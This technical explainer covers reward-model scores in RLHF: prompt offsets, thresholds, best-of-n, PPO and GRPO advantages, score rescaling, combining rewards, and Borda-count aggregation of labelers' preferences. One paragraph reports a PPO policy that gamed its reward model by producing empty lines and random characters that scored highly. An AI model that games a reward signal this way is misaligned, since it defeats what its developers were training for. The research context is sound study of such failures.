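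- With one fixed instruction in place of every prompt, responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores. Differences between the original prompts made up 44% to 59% of the variance.

The scores depend on whether a response fits its prompt. But the reward model no longer received the original prompts when they were replaced with a fixed instruction, so that result suggests that much of the variation between prompts comes from what the responses to each prompt have in common, such as their topic or style. On HelpSteer, the same substitution reduced the correlation between average scores and average human ratings across prompts from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the useful information in the scores probably concerns how well the responses fit their prompts, though a fixed instruction is also an unusual input that could disturb the scores in other ways.

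None of these measurements identifies the best reward model for a filter. In a group of nine reward models, the best one selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points higher than those selected by the model with the smallest share of variance between prompts, the model whose scores dropped most on wrong prompts, and the model with the highest RewardBench accuracy.

### Fixed thresholds and average scores

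A score threshold chosen on one dataset may be much stricter or looser on another. For each of six models, the researchers set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

More of HelpSteer2's responses may have passed the threshold because they are better. Those that passed for Amazon's reward model had an average rating of about 3.3, similar to the average on HelpSteer. But the share of very poor responses, rated below 2, rose from 0.4–2.2% on HelpSteer to 4.0–4.9% on HelpSteer2. A developer who needs to keep bad answers below a certain rate would have to recheck the threshold on each new kind of prompt.

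For uses such as blocking unsafe answers or deciding which model should handle a request, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. A threshold can then represent, for example, a 90% chance that an answer is acceptable. A method such as Platt scaling can't correct offsets between prompts, though, because it applies the same curve to every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried calibration formulas that took the prompt's baseline and the centered score as separate inputs. These formulas could have corrected offsets, but selections based on them were not clearly better than those based on raw scores.

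Average scores have a similar problem when language models answer different prompts. The researchers assigned each of five language models one of four sets of prompts, tried twenty different assignments, and ranked the five by average score each time. The ranking differed from the one based on all prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Centering the scores didn't clearly help, so it is safer to give every language model the same prompts.

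### Making scores comparable

A developer who filters data can avoid comparing scores between prompts by keeping the top-scoring response to each one. But then the best of four bad answers stays in the data. On one half of the HelpSteer prompts, the responses that ArmoRM scored highest for each prompt had a mean rating of 3.24, while the 30% of the whole pool that it scored highest had a mean rating of 3.40.

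**Rating targets.** Training on ratings gives the network a reason to get the averages right. If eⱼ is the score of response j minus its rating, and ē is the mean of these errors for one prompt, the squared-error loss for n responses to that prompt splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

Adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the first part, because it shifts every error and their mean by the same amount. The second part is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, so it penalizes a wrong offset.

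Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the second part matters. They trained small reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways: with each prompt's correct mean rating, with the mean of another prompt chosen at random, or without the second part of the loss. Everything else was the same. The results for the models with 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,123 new prompts, are averages over five training runs:

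| Mean rating used in training | Accuracy within prompts | Mean rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| From another prompt | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |

The models trained without mean ratings were the most accurate within prompts, but they selected responses rated 0.12 points lower than the models trained with the correct means did. The models trained with the correct means selected higher-rated responses in all five runs, and in all five runs with 0.6-billion-parameter models. The differences in accuracy are small, but a developer who chose a reward model by accuracy would have picked a worse one for selecting responses.

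In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and others on ratings. The Bradley-Terry models were about as good as those trained on ratings at picking the best of four responses to a HelpSteer prompt, and the 0.016-point difference could easily be chance. The models trained on ratings did 0.18 points better at selecting the top 30% of the whole pool.

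The better models have an advantage in these experiments because they learned from the same kind of human rating that is used to measure success. It's also unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. The researchers trained one small policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centered scores, and the judges found no difference between them. But neither policy clearly beat the model it started from, so the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

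Preference data can also determine the offsets if annotators compare answers to different prompts. The two prompts' offsets then no longer cancel, and enough such comparisons leave only one constant undetermined, the one shared by all prompts in Skalse and colleagues' result.

Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes it hard to label the better one correctly. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because average answer quality also varies from prompt to prompt. In their simplified model of an annotator, doubling the spread of quality can raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

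They tested the idea with 40,000 simulated comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using existing reward models in place of annotators. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts were better at picking the best of 500 completions. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality and smaller when they were very different.

This doesn't establish that the method makes scores comparable, because picking the best of 500 completions of one prompt doesn't require comparing scores across prompts. Another problem is that the simulated annotators chose between answers to different questions by comparing a reward model's scores, which may themselves contain arbitrary offsets. It's unclear how consistently people could judge whether a recipe is better than an explanation of contract law.

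**Training on user reactions.** Peng and colleagues designed WildReward partly so that one threshold could filter out unacceptable responses to any query. They tested it on 948 responses from real conversations by measuring how often a response that users liked scored higher than one they disliked, even when the two answered different queries. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained on pairs. The test probably favored WildReward, because the test labels came from nearly the same automatic procedure as its training labels. On the HelpSteer pool, which human annotators rated, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the 30% of responses WildReward scored highest had a mean rating of 3.24, no better than the result for the Skywork models, which learned only from pairs.

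## How is the score used to select completions and train a model?

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. It leaves the language model unchanged and depends only on the order of the scores, but it takes more computation because each answer given to a user requires n generations and n scoring calls.

Best-of-n sampling multiplies a completion's probability by about n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the policy's outputs for the prompt that score lower. The completion has n chances to be sampled, and it is selected only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the factor is nearly 16 for the highest-scoring completions and about 0.0005 for the median one. It can't exceed n, no matter how far a completion's score is above the rest.

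The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of completions changes overall. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over completions drawn from the new distribution. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n if no scores tie, which is 1.84 for n = 16 and only 3.17 for n = 64.

### Training on the winners

In rejection sampling, a developer scores several completions of each prompt, keeps the best ones and fine-tunes the language model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert recommends 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt. A developer can keep the best completion of each prompt or the highest-scoring completions overall. Lambert warns that the second option can favor easy prompts. Prompt offsets can also distort the second option, but not the first.

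After selection, the scores don't affect training. A completion selected by a margin of 0.01 counts as much in fine-tuning as one selected by a margin of 5, and the rejected completions aren't used. Reward-weighted regression keeps more of the information by training on all the completions and weighting each one by exp(r/β), where r is the completion's score and β is a number the developer chooses. With β = 1, a completion that scores 2 points higher than another gets 7.4 times the weight. Prompt offsets matter again with this method, because an offset multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same factor. Prompts with high offsets therefore dominate the training unless the developer makes each prompt's weights add up to one.

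All these weights are positive, so training never directly lowers the probability of a bad completion. Reinforcement learning does, because it subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, from each score, so completions below the baseline get a negative weight. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) found that this "negative gradient" generally helps, as does sampling fresh completions from the policy during training. Both helped most when the reference policy rarely produced the highest-reward completions. When it often did, supervised training on good completions could be enough.

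### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over completions from the policy π, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The derivation of the solution, which is also the starting point of DPO, takes a few lines. Writing the KL divergence as an average puts both terms under one E:

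E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] = −β E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π*. For two completions of one prompt, Z(x) cancels:

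π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

Only the score gap appears here, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimum. The gap is divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer who copies β from another recipe but uses a different reward model may therefore set a much stronger or weaker penalty than in the original recipe.

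The table shows the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two completions:

| β | Score gap of 0.1 (52.5% prefer y₁) | Score gap of 1 (73.1% prefer y₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 485 million |

With β = 1, the factor equals the odds that a person prefers the first completion. With β = 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' summarization experiments, the factor equals those odds raised to the 20th power. At this value, if the reference policy wrote the two completions equally often, the optimal policy would almost never write the second one, even though 27% of people would prefer it.

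Trained policies usually stop well short of this optimum. The PPO summary of the Reddit post about the girlfriend scored 4.533 points higher than the human one, so the factor for that pair would be e^90.7, or about 10³⁹. Odds that large are impossible to reach, or even measure, with a realistic amount of training. Huang's team trained for a million episodes, and the policy that such a run produces depends on its length and learning rate as well as on β.

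### PPO: one score, many tokens

PPO works towards this target token by token. The reward for a whole completion is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The program can therefore apply the penalty at every token, but it applies the score only at the last one.

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.2. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 3 = 0.055. If the two probabilities were swapped, the token would receive a bonus of 0.055 instead. If every token in a 50-token summary is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the penalties add up to 2.75. One summary in Huang and colleagues' logs scored 4.50 at its end token, and a penalty of that size would reduce its reward to 1.75.

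Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the completions similar to those the reward model was trained on. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their labelers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, so these judgments gave the reward model little basis for scoring coherence. The reward used to train the policy therefore only partly measured what the labelers had been asked to judge.

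A score at the end of the text doesn't show how much each of the 50 tokens contributed to it. To assign credit to individual tokens, PPO uses a second network, the value network, which estimates after each token how much reward is still to come. If that estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.6 after a token with a penalty of 0.05, the result is 0.55 better than expected. A token's advantage is the sum of this difference and the differences for all later tokens, with smaller weights for later tokens. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

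In Huang and colleagues' setup, the weight on a surprise falls by 5% per token, so a surprise 50 tokens later gets only 8% of the full weight. The opening words of a summary therefore get most of their credit through the value network's estimates and little directly from the final score.

Both teams start the value network from the reward model's weights, which already contain much of what predicts a high score. At first, the value network gives the same outputs as the reward model, which are mostly negative before the end token. Training then turns these outputs into estimates of the final reward. Stiennon and colleagues keep the value network separate from the policy so that early value updates can't damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

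The value network must also learn the prompt offset. If a prompt's scores are all 10 points too high, the network's predictions for that prompt must rise by 10 points. Until they do, every completion of the prompt looks better than predicted, and PPO reinforces whatever the policy wrote. These updates cancel out on average over many samples, but they add noise to training.

A fixed β doesn't fully determine how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and automatically adjusted β by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy had moved too far. Adjusting β also makes the scale of the scores less important. If all the scores doubled, the optimal policy at a given KL divergence would stay the same, and β would settle at twice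 its former value.

### GRPO: scores compared within a group

A value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it's hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the score comes only at the end. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The average score of a prompt's group, 64 completions in that case, serves as the baseline, and every token in a completion gets the same advantage:

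A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*DeepSeekMath* points out that this group-relative calculation suits reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the group mean removes the prompt offset exactly, so a value network doesn't need to learn it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the gaps between scores.

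The three summaries of the Reddit post can serve as a small group. The table shows their advantages for the actual scores, for scores 10 points higher, and for scores a hundred times smaller:

| | PPO summary | Human summary | Supervised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 2.874 | −1.659 | −3.415 |
| Minus the mean | 3.61 | −0.93 | −2.68 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1.36 | −0.35 | −1.01 |
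| Scores plus 10 | 12.874 | 8.341 | 6.585 |
| Minus the mean | 3.61 | −0.93 | −2.68 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1.36 | −0.35 | −1.01 |
| Scores divided by 100 | 0.029 | −0.017 | −0.034 |
| Minus the mean | 0.036 | −0.009 | −0.027 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1.36 | −0.35 | −1.01 |

With the actual scores, the reward model predicts that 98.9% of people would prefer the PPO summary to the human one. With the smallest scores, it predicts 51.1%, but the advantages are the same in both cases.

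*DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the scores but not the penalty. By the formula for the optimal policy, dividing a prompt's scores by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. With the paper's coefficient of 0.04, the effective β is 0.106 for the actual scores above, whose standard deviation is 2.65, and 0.00106 for the smallest scores. For a given score gap, GRPO therefore lets the policy move furthest from the reference policy on the prompts where the completions' scores differ least. The effective β also changes during training, as the spread of the completions' scores changes.

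Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare three treatments of the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, a variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. A scalar reward model rarely gives every completion in a group exactly the same score, so discarding groups with zero standard deviation does little about near-ties.

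The evidence on whether to divide by the group's standard deviation is mixed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, argues that dividing weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Chang and colleagues dropped the division when they trained Amazon's Rufus-Air to search the web. They calculate that, with division, a single successful answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point in partial credit. In a test that changed only this setting, the version without division solved more held-out problems at every comparison (55.8% to 64.8%, against 49.7% to 58.7%).

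Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found no such benefit when they trained a small model to call software tools. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with it, but failed to learn the required format. The rewards in both experiments came from graders or automatic checks, so neither experiment shows whether removing the division helps with Bradley-Terry scores. Keeping the gap size seems better justified for those scores, since the gap at least estimates how consistently people would choose one completion over the other.

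GRPO's original formula also divides each completion's contribution by its length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies as a source of length bias. If two answers score equally far below the group average, the formula penalizes each token of a 1,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token answer.

### Other ways to rescale the score

Developers also rescale scores before they reach the training algorithm, and the choice can matter as much as the choice of β.

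Ziegler and colleagues normalize reward model scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over completions from the reference policy. They retrained the reward model up to 19 times during a run, each time with a new random head, and the normalization kept the scale consistent. But the variance includes differences between prompts, which depend partly on arbitrary offsets. Suppose two reward models predict the same preferences, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. One has no offsets between prompts, and the other has offsets with a standard deviation of 2. Normalization divides the first model's scores by 1 and the second's by √5 (about 2.24). With the same nominal β, the KL penalty is therefore more than twice as strong relative to the reward for the policy trained on the second model, even though both models fit the preference data equally well.

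Stiennon and colleagues only add a constant to the scores, so that the human-written summaries average zero. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, using its labelers' example answers. This shift doesn't change the optimal policy, but it gives the value network a sensible starting level and affects any rule that uses a fixed score, such as assigning −1 to unfinished summaries.

**Whitening.** Some PPO programs whiten the rewards in each batch by dividing them by their standard deviation. The program that Huang and colleagues describe subtracts the mean before dividing and adds it back afterward. The divisor changes from batch to batch, so the same completion can get a different reward depending on the other completions in its batch. In their experiments, whitening the rewards led to shorter summaries, which another language model preferred less often. PPO also whitens the advantages, without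 adding the mean back. This happens after the score and the penalty are combined, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between the score and the penalty.

A developer can also clip the scores, for instance to between −5 and 5, so that a few extreme values don't dominate a batch. This erases any differences between scores beyond the same limit, and the prompt offset determines which scores are affected. If the offset puts all of a prompt's completions above 5, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. PPO also clips changes in token probabilities, which is separate from clipping scores. This removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates.

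Some papers present rescaling as a way to stabilize training. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that a policy trained with PPO on raw scores soon produced empty lines and random characters that the reward model scored highly. After the researchers normalized the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training was stable but slow. They attribute the slowness to PPO's cautious updates. Training may also have been slow because the raw scores had a standard deviation above 1. In that case, normalizing them also strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, much as a larger β would have.

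**Log-sigmoid.** All the methods so far except clipping shift or stretch the scores of a prompt evenly. Wang and colleagues, in their work on transforming rewards, bend the scale instead. They call a completion good if a person would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want a policy that writes completions in proportion to

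π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

Comparing this with the optimal policy π* shows which reward produces it:

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Far below the reference, this reward rises almost point for point with the score. Above the reference, it levels off toward 0, which it cannot exceed, and a completion 5 points above the reference gets −0.007. For the two completions that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, raw scores with β = 1 shift the odds by a factor of 10, while the transformed reward shifts them by a factor of 1.01. With β = 0.05, the factors are about 10²⁰ and 1.2.

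The reference score is necessary because the transformation is curved, so its effect depends on where a score falls on the curve. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt would therefore change the result. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes this offset. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile score among 64 responses from the supervised model, which set a demanding but achievable standard.

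At the same KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed rewards beat the supervised model more often than policies trained on raw scores. Two other language models judged the comparisons. One was trained on the same preference dataset as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

The main options compare as follows:

| Rescaling | Prompt offset | Size of the score gap |
|---|---|---|
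| Mean 0, variance 1 over the reference policy | Stays, and affects the divisor | Divided by one number for all prompts |
| Reference completions at mean 0 | Stays | Unchanged |
| Batch whitening | Stays, and affects the divisor | Divided by a number that changes with each batch |
| Clipping | Stays, and affects which scores are capped | Lost outside the limits |
| Group mean subtracted | Removed | Unchanged |
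| Group mean subtracted, then division by the standard deviation | Removed | Lost; only relative sizes within the group remain |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference score | Removed | Shrinks above the reference |

### Combining several reward models

Developers often want a policy to be good in more than one respect, such as helpful and harmless, so they train a separate reward model for each. The simplest way to combine the models is to add their scores. The prompt offsets cause no problem in training with a KL penalty, because their sum is just another prompt offset. The relative scale of the scores does cause a problem, because a gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. A plain sum could therefore penalize a typo that everyone notices more than a safety problem that a quarter of labelers overlook. Weighting the scores can correct this, but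 the preference data don't determine the right weights, because no labeler compared a gain in one quality with a loss in the other.

Adding raw scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. Both pairs of log-odds add up to 4.39, so the raw sum ranks them equally. The log-sigmoid rewards add up to log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 for the first response and log(0.99 × 0.45) ≈ log 0.45 for the second, which favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 when β = 1. If people judge the two qualities of a given response independently, the products 0.81 and 0.45 are the probabilities that each response is good in both. Independence seems doubtful for qualities that overlap, such as accuracy and helpfulness.

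The mismatch is worse when one of the rewards isn't a Bradley-Terry score. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes training an image generator on a preference score together with a checklist that gives 0 or 1. The reward with the larger spread dominated the sum, and the weights were very hard to tune. The paper solved this with a method from Liu and colleagues that normalizes each reward within its group before adding the rewards together.

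Liu and colleagues designed the method for a related problem. Suppose a group has two completions, and each is given two pass-or-fail checks worth one point each. If one completion fails both checks and the other passes one, their total rewards are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, although passing two checks should count for more. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, by up to 6.3 percentage points on a mathematics competition for one small model.

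With a scalar reward model, though, normalizing each reward separately can turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose completion A scores 2.03 and fails a correctness check worth 1 point, while completion B scores 2.00 and passes. After normalization, A gains 0.71 from the score and loses 0.71 on the check, and B does the reverse. Both total zero, so a meaningless gap of 0.03 has cancelled the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Without normalization, B would have had the higher sum (3.00 against 2.03). But if A had scored 7, the wrong answer would have had the higher sum by a wide margin.

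Liu and colleagues also found that weights alone may not make a policy prioritize the more important reward. If another reward is much easier to earn, the policy may optimize for that one whatever its weight. They therefore give the easier reward only when the more important one reaches a threshold. This works well when the important reward is correctness. It is riskier when that reward is a Bradley-Terry score, because the scores' offsets vary by prompt, which makes a fixed threshold easier to reach on some prompts than on others.

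### Raw scores in the Rufus-Air recipe

In the last training stage of Rufus-Air, for example, Chang and colleagues at Amazon applied GRPO to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, using 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. They had noticed that answers grew longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and the answers had not been checked for harmful or incoherent content in any earlier stage.

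When the team first used all the HH-RLHF prompts, the policy got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They then removed prompts whose example responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. They also dropped prompts with complex instructions, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met all the constraints. This fits the reward model's weak result for precise instructions on RewardBench 2.

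The length penalty left negative scores unchanged, perhaps because it multiplies the score by a factor below one, which would raise a negative score. Because of this exception, where the arbitrary zero falls can determine which answer training favors. Suppose the penalty halves the score of a long answer, and the policy writes a long answer that scores 3 and a short one that scores 2. The long answer's reward drops to 1.5, so training favors the short one. If the prompt's offset were 5 points lower, the long answer would score −2 and the short one −3. The penalty wouldn't apply, and training would favor the long answer, although the reward model's predicted preference is the same in both cases. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, doesn't fix this, because the penalty has already changed the gap between the scores.

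The stage still improved the policy on the benchmark it was meant to improve. Arena-Hard v2 measures how often a judge, here Claude Sonnet 4, prefers a model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4:

| | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06% | 89.05% |
| Creative writing | 38.56% | 52.97% |

The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points, so the gains came with little loss elsewhere. Even after its large improvement in creative writing, Rufus-Air remained behind GLM-4.5-Air, another model trained from the same base, which won 60.3% of its comparisons. The results come from one run and one judge. The team also tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, which may have slightly inflated the result if those scores influenced when they stopped.

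## Whose preferences does the score represent, and are they values?

A reward model's scores usually derive from choices that particular people were paid to make under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, in which candidates flagged sensitive texts, ranked completions and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI favored candidates who agreed with its own researchers on at least about 75% of the flags and rankings, so the labelers shared some of the researchers' judgments from the start. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

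Other people's views shaped the scores too. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI employees were the first on the customer waitlist. The labelers had to guess what customers wanted without knowing how those customers would use a completion. Ouyang's team claim only to have aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and themselves.

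### The same people under different instructions

When contractors labeled the data for training the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. But for the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, and the researchers write that these two are what they "really care about". A contractor comparing a useful answer to a dangerous request with a refusal would have reason to choose the answer under the first instruction and the refusal under the second. A reward model trained on choices made under the second instruction could therefore rank the two responses in the opposite order from one trained under the first, even if the contractor's own views hadn't changed.

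Smaller instructions to labelers can also affect the scores. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately. Its developers suspect that the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give figures for the effect of a labeling rule. In half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

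| Training data | Harmful answer scores above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two halves contain different conversations, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, all three models were trained on data from one public dataset of "human preferences", and they differ in which answers they score highly.

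### What one score becomes when people disagree

A reward model is not given the labeler's identity or the rule the labeler followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. Without it, the model has to combine the choices of all its labelers into a single score.

Suppose 80% of labelers slightly prefer completion A to completion B. A reward model trained only on their choices would score A 0.5 higher than B, which corresponds to picking A 62.2% of the time. The other 20% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4, and pick A 1.8% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 50.2% of the comparisons, so a model fitted to that data would score A only 0.006 higher. This near-tie matches neither group's preference, nor the average of the two groups' gaps, which is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4, in favor of B. If the minority's gap grew from 4 to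 100, A's share of the pooled comparisons would fall only to 49.8%, because the minority already picks B 98.2% of the time and can't go above 100%.

The merging can hurt a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. In an example with invented numbers, these users make up 80% of the total, and each loses 1 unit of value because the information is a distraction. The other 20% gain 20 units each. Including the information therefore adds an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But if everyone chooses the answer that suits them better, 80% choose the one without the grant, and the fitted gap is log 4 = 1.39 in favor of leaving it out. The gap would be the same if the information were worth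 2 units to each low-income student, or 2,000. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of leaving the grant out by 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that catered to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two completions, standard preference learning merges judges' preferences by ranking the completions by Borda count, a voting rule. A completion's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

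Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose the data are unlimited, every pair of completions of a prompt appears equally often, and the network can give each completion any score. At the scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, its derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero:

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)] = 0, with the sum over all completions z.

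The average predicted win rate of y therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the score r(y), so a completion with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Counting each person's choice in each pair gives the totals below, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on the same choices gives the scores:

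| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices won | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Fitted score, with blue set to 0 | 0.31 | 0 | −1.24 |

Red has the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. The fitted model predicts that 58% would choose red over blue, but only 40% do. Red scores higher than blue because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

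Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from the score. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors options that most people find acceptable and penalizes divisive ones. Critics of the rule object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

The winner also depends on which completions are in the data. Blue wins if green is removed. It also wins if the data contain four nearly identical shades of blue and people are evenly split among them, because each shade then has 13.5 wins and red has 13. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in a sample could change which answer scores highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives completions less weight when many others are similar, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

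Labelers can also exploit the rule. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, blue wins with 6, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

Routine data cleaning can change the rule. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks completions by the number of pairs they win (the Copeland rule), which puts blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as was usually the case for InstructGPT. But the majority is then just that one person's choice, so we can probably infer little about the wider population from this guarantee.

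Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every completion. Departures caused by careless mistakes may come close to meeting these conditions. Those in the grant example don't, because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are.

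Real reward models score all completions with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that trains only a linear head on fixed features can score B above A even if every labeler prefers A. This can happen because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong. Developers usually train the features as well, but later work found similar failures in richer models.

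### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

One remedy is to replace the single score with a distribution. In one version of distributional preference learning, the network gives each completion a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer y₁ is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A completion that some judges like and others reject gets a large spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the data mixed two rules, though nobody had labeled which was which.

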